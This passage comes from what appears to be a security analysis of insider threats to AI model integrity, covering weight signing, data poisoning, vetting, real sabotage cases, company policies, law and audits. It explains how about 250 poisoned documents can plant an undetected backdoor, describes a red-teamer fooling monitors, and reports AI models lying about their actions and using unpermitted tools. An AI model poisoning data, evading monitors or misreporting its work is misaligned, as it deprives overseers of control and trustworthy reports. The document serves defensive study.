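| Key or log custodian | Signing alone, or rewriting entries that witnesses have covered | Each signature, and any missing summary of the log | Refusing to cooperate, or leaking what the log contains |
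| Executive | Personally loading weights that nobody else approved | Overrides and orders that go through the company's systems | Pressure on approvers, and the power to change rules, staff and goals |
| Two colluding employees | Most unapproved changes, if software draws the approvers | Both people's actions | Whatever their two jobs allow them to do and hide together |
| AI agent with an engineer's permissions | Everything the engineer can't do alone, including giving the second approval | The commands it runs | Flaws in data or code that it writes and people approve |

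The table describes the best case, because it assumes that nobody finds a flaw in the safeguards themselves.

### Jobs that involve finished weights

Without safeguards, a server administrator would be among the most dangerous people on this list. If an administrator loads different weights, the safeguards keep customers' requests from reaching that machine. An administrator who edits the weights in memory risks being caught at the next unannounced rehash. The safeguards are weaker against someone with physical access to the chips.

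None of the safeguards prevents an administrator from withholding the service. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) describes a network engineer who legitimately administered San Francisco's fibre-optic network and denied the city control over parts of it. Such a lockout is at least obvious, and a company can prepare for it by having several administrators and storing recovery credentials where no administrator can change them alone.

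A release engineer can't deploy an unapproved checkpoint but may decide which checkpoint to propose for approval. If training produced ten candidates and one had a weakness that the usual tests miss, the engineer could propose that one. Its hashes and history would be genuine and its scores good. Someone else should therefore choose the tests, and the log should list the rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them.

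Custodians can delay a release more easily than they can falsify one. With a 3-of-5 key, a single custodian cannot sign or block a release alone, and three would have to refuse to stop it.

The safeguards work well against people who can interfere only after the company has approved a specific hash. A researcher who helps train the model can interfere before that approval.

### Why a harmful model can pass every check

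The central argument against relying on these safeguards has four steps:

1. The serving machines accept only weights whose hash the company has approved.
2. The company approves a checkpoint if it came from an approved training run, its records are complete and its test scores are good.
3. A researcher who prepares the examples for that run influences what the model learns.
4. Tests are unlikely to reveal a behaviour that appears only after a trigger the testers don't know.

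A researcher with bad intentions could therefore get a harmful model approved, signed, logged and served without forging anything. The safeguards let a company verify that somebody authorized a change, but not that the change is harmless. Even a perfect check of the training run wouldn't help, because an auditor who repeated the run with the same poisoned data would get the same bad model.

The third step depends on how much data it takes to change a model's behaviour. In the 2025 experiments mentioned earlier, Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to do this in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne put the average document at 1,150 tokens, or fewer than 300,000 tokens in total. They also use a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per weight, which means the imaginary model would train on 20 trillion tokens. The 250 documents would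 account for about one token in 70 million.

The imaginary model is about 77 times as large as the largest one in those experiments, so applying the result to it is an extrapolation. Banerjee and Aarne consider the extrapolation fair. They cite a separate study of 24 models in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones.

Outsiders can also poison a model's training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safety rules. But an outsider can't control whether planted text gets past the company's filters or has the intended effect. An insider who works on fine-tuning is more likely to succeed, since most fine-tuning data comes from private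 sources and the insider can see how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably check fine-tuning data less strictly than text from the internet, where they expect attacks. They didn't measure this, but a company can easily check whether it is true of its own data.

Approvers would struggle to find the bad examples by reading. Suppose the fine-tuning set has one million examples, of which 250 are malicious. An approver who reads 1,000 at random has a chance of

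1 − 0.99975¹⁰⁰⁰ = 22%

of seeing even one. Reading 10,000 raises the chance to 92%. But if the approver recognises only one malicious example in ten, the chance of catching the problem falls back to 22%.

Poisoned training examples may be hard to recognise. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to filter them out even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. Other research that Banerjee and Aarne cite shows that a model can acquire a backdoor by generalising from its training data, so neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour has to appear there. They know of no technique for detecting either kind of poisoning. Simpler poisoning is easier to find because the trigger appears in the data as plain text.

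A company can still make poisoning harder. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to approve changes to a dataset, recording every step that filters or transforms it, and noting which model wrote each artificial example. They also suggest planting known bad samples to check that the filters still catch them. Another proposal is to divide the filters among separate teams so that no insider understands all of them. That would slow the work, and the few people who did know the whole system would have more power.

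Banerjee and Aarne's last line of defence is to assume that the model may be compromised anyway. The company would restrict what the model can do, run it in an isolated environment and monitor its output for harmful actions. This approach, known as AI control, doesn't depend on finding the bad examples. They consider it the least developed of the defences they discuss.

### Colluding employees and executives

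When software picks two approvers at random from a large group, one accomplice adds little to an engineer's chance of getting a bad change approved. Collusion is more dangerous when two people's jobs complement each other. For example, a researcher who prepares fine-tuning data and a reviewer who is the only other person who understands it can agree to overlook a problem that nobody else would recognise. Two colluding key holders have less power, because the serving machines would reject a release without the necessary approvals and log entry.

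A company can look for such combinations systematically. Five of the table's seven rows are individual human roles, and one is the AI agent. These six roles form 15 pairs of different roles and six pairs within the same role, few enough to discuss one by one. If any pair could both change the model and hide the change, the company should move one of the duties to somebody else.

An executive may not need an accomplice to get past the safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders often already have the authority to override security controls, can explain unusual access as a business need, and may influence the reviews that are supposed to check them. They worry most about a future period of sudden progress, when a chief executive could be tempted to use that authority to give a very capable model a secret loyalty, then use the model to sway policy or public opinion.

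Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests with software that the company itself had chosen to install. A regulator who compared the software's hash with the manufacturer's approved value would have found a match, so the check would not have exposed the cheating.

It can also be unclear whether a change ordered by an executive is unauthorized. If a chief executive orders a change that makes a model favour the company's political positions, and the approvers agree, the company has authorized it by its own rules. Banerjee and Aarne note that newspapers and social media companies already enforce editorial policies, and that there is no clear line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty. A company that wants to limit its executives has to decide beforehand which changes they may not order, and give the board or an outside body the power to refuse those changes.

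Such a limit needs technical backing. Executives shouldn't administer the approval system or hold shares of the signing key, and any change to the approval rules should automatically alert the board and the outside auditor. Approvers also need protection from being fired for refusing a change. An executive could still apply pressure, but only by giving orders to people who could refuse or later testify about those orders.

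### An AI agent with an engineer's permissions

An AI agent that works under an engineer's login can do whatever the engineer can do. In a memo for the US government, Pistillo and colleagues define an insider as an entity with authorized access whose actions can cause harm, whether intentionally or not. That definition covers both a model that pursues a goal of its own and one that misunderstands an instruction and ruins a dataset. They found that most official frameworks describe an insider as a person or as personnel, so existing programmes may not cover AI agents.

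Besides the secret code changes described earlier, AI models in research settings have lied about what they did and secretly tried to use tools they had no permission for. Agents might behave this way in ordinary use too, which is reason enough to limit their permissions. The same limits would reduce the harm from mistakes.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. That goes too far, because several differences affect which safeguards will work:

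| | Human engineer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | Can lose a job or go to prison | May not respond to threats at all |
| Independence | Two engineers usually have different motives and blind spots | Two copies of one model probably share the same faults |
| Speed | Makes a limited number of changes a day | Can make far more than people can review |
| Monitoring | Objects to constant surveillance and can talk to colleagues in private | The company can record every command and message |
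| Testing | Nobody can rerun an employee's decision | The company can test copies in many staged situations |

The company should use the advantages in the last two rows. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial testing in the environment where the agent will work, continuous monitoring that can block an action, and controls that limit the damage when testing and monitoring fail. They also recommend clear rules on what behaviour would lead to an agent losing its access. The imaginary company could give each agent its own identity with fewer permissions than its engineer has, so that an agent assigned to tidy up code can't change training data.

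Those measures leave the same gap for an AI agent as for the human researcher. If an agent writes 50,000 fine-tuning examples and its engineer approves them after reading 50, the record will correctly name the agent and the engineer, but nobody will have checked the other 49,950. Thiergart and colleagues say that many of the SL5 draft's defences against foreign states also help against misaligned models, but their first version includes no measures specific to such models.

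### What real cases show

The best-known case of an insider disrupting AI training comes from ByteDance, which dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company accused him of tampering with a research project in June and July because he was dissatisfied with how it allocated resources. It sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) but said that official projects and other business were unaffected. Fortune (2024) reported that posts on Chinese social media alleged up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance called the rumours seriously exaggerated.

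The trial court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the larger claim and the demand for a public apology, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in October 2026.

Tian and his former colleagues agree that he interfered with training, but on little else. In a podcast that month, he said he had stopped a fellow intern's programs about five times in roughly ten days, using a script that ChatGPT helped him write. He said the intern had been shutting down other people's work, and he denied touching anyone else's experiments. Several former colleagues signed a very different account, which 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) summarises. They allege that he sabotaged two projects over nearly five months, made the damage look like random faults and attended the team's meetings to find the cause.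 The first ruling, as reported, doesn't settle which account is right.

If the colleagues are right, the safeguards would have helped a lot. They allege that Tian corrupted the weights of an openly available model that one project depended on. The problem disappeared when someone downloaded a fresh copy, and nobody suspected sabotage. Comparing the weights in use with the publisher's hash would probably have exposed the change. The colleagues also allege that a demonstration model, which Tian presented as the product of his own large training project, was really an existing open model. The colleague who deployed it couldn't see how it worked. A provenance record would have made this swap difficult, because the company's training system would have had no record of producing that model.

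The team discovered the tampering by chance on July 30, 2024, when somebody noticed altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. Those records already existed, but nobody had a reason to check them until then. If, as Tian says, he only stopped programs, hashes and signatures would have made no difference, and the company would have needed to prevent interns from stopping one another's jobs.

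A criminal case in Beijing involved a much cruder act. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes an engineer whose company had moved his department to a new group of servers. The company told staff they no longer had permission to use the old servers, and all of them confirmed receiving the message. But his old login still worked. In September 2024 he used it to start deleting another department's files and then went home. The deletion ran for more than 17 hours before anyone stopped it, and it affected about 89 terabytes, including AI models and their training data. He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed in June 2026.

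The company relied on a written instruction when it should have closed the accounts. Signatures wouldn't have prevented the deletion either, though write-once copies of the files would have made it far less damaging.

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device in an executive conference room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that staff found the device plugged into the back of a television about two days after someone installed it. Prosecutors allege that security cameras filmed the engineer near the room on several dates and that he had no authority to enter it. He is presumed innocent, and his lawyers have asked the public to withhold judgment. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers want AI companies to control employees'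 access to sensitive information more tightly. The allegation concerns secrecy, not changes to a model, but it is a reminder that an insider may target people and meeting rooms, which checks on weights do not protect.

None of these cases involved a proven backdoor in a model that customers used. Insiders may rarely attempt one, or successful attempts may have gone unnoticed. The known cases were discovered because jobs failed, files disappeared or somebody found a physical object, so they provide little evidence of how common quiet sabotage is.

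### How well the safeguards hold up

Supporters of these safeguards can accept that a signed model may be harmful and still argue that the safeguards make an insider's task much harder. They have four reasons, each of which applies better to some kinds of attack than to others.

With these safeguards, an insider needs accomplices to swap a model or edit finished weights, because one person can no longer release anything alone. Poisoning the training data is much less likely to require accomplices, because the insider doesn't need to corrupt approvers who can't recognise the problem. If two independent approvers each missed 95% of poisoned releases, 90% would get past both of them. A third approver would reduce that only to 86%. The company would gain more by giving one approver enough time and better tools to examine the data.

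With witnesses and write-once storage, an insider can't easily erase the record of what happened. In the ByteDance case, login records quickly narrowed down the suspects, but the team had them only because nobody had deleted them, and nobody used them until a colleague came across the altered code. Evidence of poisoning is harder to interpret than login records. A provenance record can show who supplied a dataset, but not whether that person wrote the 250 malicious documents, knew about them or copied them from a website by mistake. Recording who added each example, and where it came from, would help investigators more than a single hash for the whole dataset.

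**The safeguards make quick, secret swaps hard**, which is the best argument for them. Without them, an insider with write access could replace the weights on all 200 machines in under a minute and put the originals back before morning. The safeguards force the insider to influence a training run, wait for the next release and hope that the backdoor survives any further training. At the imaginary company, which releases new weights once a month, this would take weeks. The insider would also have less control over the result, and colleagues would have more chances to notice. The company should expect some insiders to target training data instead, and shift part of its security budget there once the deployment checks work.

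Better records help deter sabotage by raising the risk of getting caught, but the punishment is hard to predict. The Beijing engineer went to prison, while Tian has so far faced only a civil judgment. 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) reports that investors have since put nearly $30 million into his start-up at a valuation of $200 million. The two men's actions differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of the courts, but a potential saboteur may notice the range of outcomes.

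American law is also unsettled. Banerjee and Aarne write that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested whether it covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. A company can reduce the uncertainty by stating in its employment contracts that secretly changing a model or its training data is a breach, since the successful claim against Tian was for breach of contract.

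Deterrence is weakest against people who believe they are doing right. Tian described his actions as simple justice, and xAI said the employee who changed Grok's prompt in February 2025 meant to help. Deterrence may not work at all on an AI agent, or on a spy who can leave the country before anyone discovers the change.

### Vetting staff, and what it costs them

If approvers can't always recognise a harmful change, the company depends more on the honesty of the people who prepare changes. The SL5 draft therefore proposes five levels of vetting. At the lowest, the company runs basic background checks, monitors the employee occasionally and requires a standard confidentiality agreement. At the two highest, it interviews the employee and their references, and verifies what they say. The company intensively monitors people who work with the most sensitive systems, and some restrictions continue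 after they leave.

Thiergart and colleagues regard this as the closest a private company can feasibly come to a government security clearance, but they leave open whether it is enough. Their standard is meant to withstand operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and an agency with those resources can fabricate a convincing background for a recruit. They suggest that companies might need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

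Government vetting does not always catch insiders either. Pistillo and colleagues' examples of insiders include Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed information to a foreign state, and Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Both had access to some of the country's most sensitive secrets. Pistillo and colleagues note that some insiders have hidden their actions for decades.

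Background checks are also a poor way to find someone whose motive develops at work. Tian had been on his team for three years, longer than any other intern. Both he and ByteDance trace his actions to a dispute within the team, though they describe it differently. He says colleagues had complained to their manager about the other intern without result. Whether or not that is true, a company that settles such disputes fairly removes one common motive for sabotage without investigating anyone's private life.

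Vetting can also harm honest employees. Suppose one of the imaginary company's 500 employees is a spy, and its vetting catches a spy 80% of the time but wrongly flags 2% of honest people. It would flag about ten honest employees and probably the spy, so more than nine in ten of those flagged would be innocent. Some might lose a promotion or their job because of a debt, a relative abroad or a reference with a grudge. The company should let flagged employees see and answer the concerns where it can, and have someone outside their team make the decision.

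It can also limit the strictest vetting to a small group. If only 20 people needed the highest level, the same error rate would wrongly flag one person less than half the time. But this group could leave out people who are able to tamper with a model. The SL5 levels depend on access to protected models and critical infrastructure, and a researcher who prepares fine-tuning data may never need to open the weights. The draft does count a model's inputs among the assets to protect, because somebody could use them to plant a backdoor. A company that follows the draft should therefore consider access to training data when it assigns the levels.

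Constant monitoring may drive away some of the people a company most needs, and employees who feel distrusted may be slower to report a mistake or a worrying colleague. Requiring a government clearance for every sensitive job would also exclude many of the company's researchers, regardless of their record, because the United States normally grants clearances only to citizens.

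## Judging a developer's safeguards from outside

Customers, regulators and insurers see almost nothing of a developer's vetting, logs or machines, so they have to rely on what the developer publishes and what it lets independent reviewers inspect. A claim such as "we protect our model weights" may mean only protection against theft, so they need to ask about tampering separately.

### Six questions, in order

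The order of the questions matters because a bad answer to an early one makes the later answers less useful. For example, proof that a company's machines load only signed checkpoints gives little assurance if the same machines load any adapter.

| Question | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which changes do the safeguards cover? | A list that includes converted copies, adapters, prompts, code and routing, compared with what the machines run | A general promise to protect weights |
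| Who can bypass the rules? | A list of roles, including administrators and executives, and what each could do alone | A statement that access is "strictly limited" |
| How often do bypasses happen? | A count that an outsider has reproduced from the machines' own records | "Rarely", or a zero that nobody can explain |
| Do machines refuse unsigned weights? | An assessor picks a machine and watches it refuse | A signature published beside the model |
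| Who outside the reporting line reads the log? | A named reader with full access whose objections led to changes | A log that nobody has the job of reading |
| Did anyone catch a staged unauthorized change? | Results of surprise tests, including the failures | A plan to run tests, or a rehearsed demonstration |

Companies can easily overestimate a safeguard's coverage, because it may work well everywhere except on a system that nobody counted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Those filters prevent misuse, not tampering, but signature checks could have the same kind of gap. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of every place where the model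 runs, including internal tools and cloud partners, and then ask which of them check signatures.

If a company says nobody can get past its rules, it probably hasn't looked hard enough, since every system has administrators. A better answer identifies who could get past each rule and explains how others would find out if they did.

An assessor can check the number of bypasses by comparing the hashes that machines report with the change log. Suppose the imaginary company's 200 machines reported 31 different hashes of weights and adapters over a year. The change log has full approvals for 28 of them and records two more as emergency bypasses. The company would report two bypasses, but the remaining hash is more worrying because nobody recorded how it got onto the machines.

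To test whether machines refuse unapproved weights, the assessor should choose a machine at random and have the company take it out of service without changing its software. The assessor can then try to load a checkpoint with one altered byte, an unsigned checkpoint, an unapproved adapter and a withdrawn release. The withdrawn release is the hardest test because its signature is still valid.

Preparing material for an outside reviewer can help a developer find incidents its own search missed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases where its models had broken into real systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth incident. The company noticed them in August while gathering material for METR,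 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

### Staging an unauthorized change

The test in the last question checks all the safeguards at once. Someone outside the team that runs the model should plan a harmless change and record a hash of the plan in the tamper-evident log beforehand. The planner can later reveal the plan to prove that the change was a test, which a real saboteur who gets caught couldn't do.

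The tests should match the jobs insiders hold. One tester could use an administrator's account to load unsigned weights, and another could submit a release whose hash doesn't match its provenance record. A third should add marked bad examples to a fine-tuning dataset, since a researcher who prepares training data faces the fewest obstacles to tampering with the model.

A small number of successful tests can't rule out a high miss rate. If the company catches all ten staged changes, it could still be missing up to 26% of such changes, because a system with that miss rate would catch ten in a row about 5% of the time. If it catches 30 out of 30, the upper limit falls to about 10%. These figures apply only to changes like the ones the testers tried.

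Test results are more convincing when they include a failure. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, and who disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered his or her notes and brainstorming. The exercise tested the monitoring of AI agents, so it doesn't show how well the company's protections for weights would perform.

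Anthropic has published less evidence about human insiders. In October 2024 the company planned to have outside experts simulate insider attacks, and its 2025 security report mentions simulated attacks but gives no results for insiders.

### What the companies promise about insiders

Anthropic narrowed the commitment in its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard shortly before putting the standard into effect in May 2025. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the version history that Anthropic (2026) publishes. On May 14, the company extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

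It's unclear whether the excluded group, which includes anyone who can request access to systems that process weights, also includes staff at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models. Anthropic required those companies to have their own protections against insiders, but an assessor should still ask whether Anthropic expects its safeguards to work against their administrators. In any case, the standard measured success by how well Anthropic could resist weight theft.

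Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 8, 2026) sets a far more ambitious goal for guarding against insiders but doesn't commit Anthropic to reaching it. The goal is one of the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which are separate from Anthropic's own plans. Once AI can fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument has to consider unauthorized changes to models, and the controls would probably have to bind everyone up to the chief executive.

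Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, because competitors with weaker protections might then take the lead. The one exception is that if Anthropic has a model this capable and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to require a strong safety argument along those lines, and to delay development if necessary.

For the same level of capability, the company's own plan consists mainly of security research, central records of AI development and AI tools to search those records. The goals in its roadmap are public targets, not firm commitments. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. An assessor should ask which part, and whether that changed any control on insiders.

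One of Anthropic's commitments is easier to check. The company promises to keep its safeguards as described in its risk reports or to report noteworthy changes. It publishes these reports every three to six months, so outsiders can compare one with the next.

Anthropic has also begun to treat tampering as a separate problem. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes attackers who might modify a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own goals. By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype on its live service checking whether outputs came from a specific set of weights. It had also started signing all model output that passes between its internal systems, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. These working measures are better evidence than a written policy, but an assessor would still want to know how much of the traffic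 the prototype checks, who can turn it off and whether it has caught a deliberately altered model.

Training data is a weaker point. Anthropic checked a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training for conflicts with its published principles for the model. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely, and a later repeat also found nothing. These results would be stronger evidence if someone had first planted bad examples to see whether the check caught them. Without such a test, outsiders can't tell whether the data was clean or the check missed problems. The check also wasn't designed to find a backdoor whose individual training examples look harmless.

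Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Of the report's claims, this one comes closest to addressing a secret loyalty planted by an insider, and the report covers it in less than a page. A short argument can be sound, but an assessor should ask for the evidence behind it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published less information that outsiders could use to judge their protection against insiders. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) lists controls for highly capable models, such as minimal access rights and regular outside security audits, but doesn't specify which insiders those controls should stop. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) treats security mainly as a way to prevent weight theft. Both companies may have strict internal rules on changing models, but outsiders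 can't tell from these documents. Both companies revise their frameworks, so an assessor should check for newer versions.

### What the security levels cover

Google DeepMind's framework refers to the five security levels in the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which rank protection by the strongest attacker it should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
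| 2 | Skilled individuals and small groups |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by the leading state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND wrote its security levels for theft and set no deadline for reaching them. A company that claims level 4 is therefore claiming that a foreign intelligence service would usually fail to steal its weights. Many of the same controls also hinder tampering, especially those that limit who can reach the machines. But caps on outgoing data don't stop a saboteur from bringing in a small adapter, and the level doesn't show whether one employee can change a system prompt.

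Anthropic applies the levels more broadly, to harm from modified weights as well as stolen ones. It recommends security roughly equal to level 4 for its two most demanding thresholds for misuse and automated research. A company that uses RAND's levels this way should explain which additional controls protect the weights' integrity.

The SL5 draft, which sets out how a company might reach the fifth level, does more to address alteration than RAND's original scheme. It covers dual authorization, accelerators that protect their own memory, and training inputs. But a company could probably meet it without attesting which weights it serves or controlling who changes system prompts.

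The target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029, so a developer that says in late 2026 that it is "working toward SL5" is describing a plan. The assessor still has to ask what protects the current model.

### What the law requires

The most relevant US law in force is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law relies on transparency, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill published that month by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and comply with it, but they can largely choose what it contains.

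The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per weight for each token of training text. The imaginary model has one trillion weights and trains on 20 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶

so it would be just over the threshold. If the model used only a tenth of its weights for each token, as some designs do, it would be well below. The strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenues above $500 million.

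According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". But the law sets no minimum standard for these protections, so a developer could comply by describing weak ones.

The word "unreleased" is ambiguous for a model that customers use through a chat product while its weights stay on the company's servers. It could mean that nobody outside the company can download the weights, so the duty continues for as long as the company serves the model, or that the model hasn't launched, so the duty ends at launch. The first reading fits the clause better, since "unreleased" seems to describe the weights, and theft or tampering can still happen after launch. The bill also has a separate word, "deploy", for making a model available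 to others. However, the second reading has some support, because the bill requires developers to publish a model's "release date" when they deploy it, and the committee refers to deployed models as released. Until a court or regulator settles the question, an assessor should ask the developer to confirm in writing that its framework covers models already in service.

The duty to report incidents is much narrower. Unauthorized access to weights, or modification or theft of them, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. For the imaginary company, that would have these consequences:

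| Event | Would the company have to report it under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| An administrator loads a backdoored model, and a recheck catches it before anyone is hurt | Probably not |
| The backdoored model causes a customer's injury | Yes, within 15 days of discovering the incident |
| An unauthorized change to the system prompt causes the same injury | Not under the rule on weights |
| An AI agent deceives the company to get around its monitoring, which clearly raises the risk of catastrophe | Yes, even if nobody is hurt |

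If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The first row of the table matters most to an assessor, because a company could find a backdoor in a model used by millions and have no duty under this rule to tell the state. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a model.

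Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They kept a ban on materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban gives some legal force to precise public promises but very little to vague ones. Companies can redact their documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years. The law also protects certain employees who report violations, but lawmakers dropped contractors from that protection.

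New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days. Members of Congress had proposed several comparable federal laws, but none had become law by early December 2026.

The European Union asks for more detail in its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The security section applies to the most capable models, usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers that sign it agree to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by AI models. The measures include background checks on people who could read or write unreleased weights, and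 checks of training data for signs of tampering.

The code also requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, and a breach can qualify even if nobody is injured. A regulator would therefore be more likely to learn of a foiled model swap under the code than under SB 53. But like SB 53, the code refers to "unreleased" weights, so an assessor should ask the same question about models already in service.

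### What outside auditors can see

A law that relies on published documents leaves outsiders dependent on whether those documents are accurate. Auditors can check this, but how much they can establish depends on their access:

| The auditor can see | Questions the auditor can answer |
|---|---|
| Published documents | Which protections the company promises, and for whom |
| The company's private reports | Whether the public version left out something important |
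| Internal systems and staff | Who can bypass the rules, how often they do, and who reads the log |
| Live machines, with permission to stage attacks | Whether the machines refuse altered weights and staff notice a bad change |

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows the difference between the first three. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the company's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards and methods. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

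That finding is a good reason not to rely on published documents alone. It is limited evidence about insiders, though, because the review concerned models that might misbehave on their own rather than employees who might alter them, and Jurkovic and colleagues tested no systems.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. A reader can have some confidence in this review because it discloses the veto and contains serious criticism. But if a company can veto any review, the published ones may be more favourable than the rest. An assessor should ask whether the company has ever blocked one.

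METR got better terms for its next review. Abdullahi (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, that METR's researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on extensive private data. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models as of mid-July might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

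Auditors with this much access are insiders too. They should be able to read logs and approvals but not to change weights, and the company should record what they do. They also need good security of their own. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

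Other developers have also given outsiders access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial assessment early in 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The assessment examined the danger from AI agents used inside the companies, so participation doesn't prove that a company would catch a human saboteur.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The company's own leaders and governing bodies decide whether it does. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in governing Anthropic, can request a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in the company. About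 once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, but this review doesn't assess whether those procedures work.

Ordinary security certificates have a similar weakness. Anthropic holds several, including ISO 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security. Such certificates are useful evidence that a company has organised its security and that an outsider has reviewed it, but they don't show whether a serving machine would reject an altered model unless the auditor tested that specifically.

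*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can tell a light audit from a thorough one. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A serious audit of the safeguards against tampering would have to examine live machines and include staged attacks.

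An auditor can publish much of what it finds without helping an attacker. It could state how many machines it tested and how many rejected altered weights, how many staged changes it tried and how many the company caught, and how many bypasses it counted. It should also state whether the company chose the tests, paid for the work or removed anything from the findings. A customer too small to commission an audit can ask for those figures before signing a contract.
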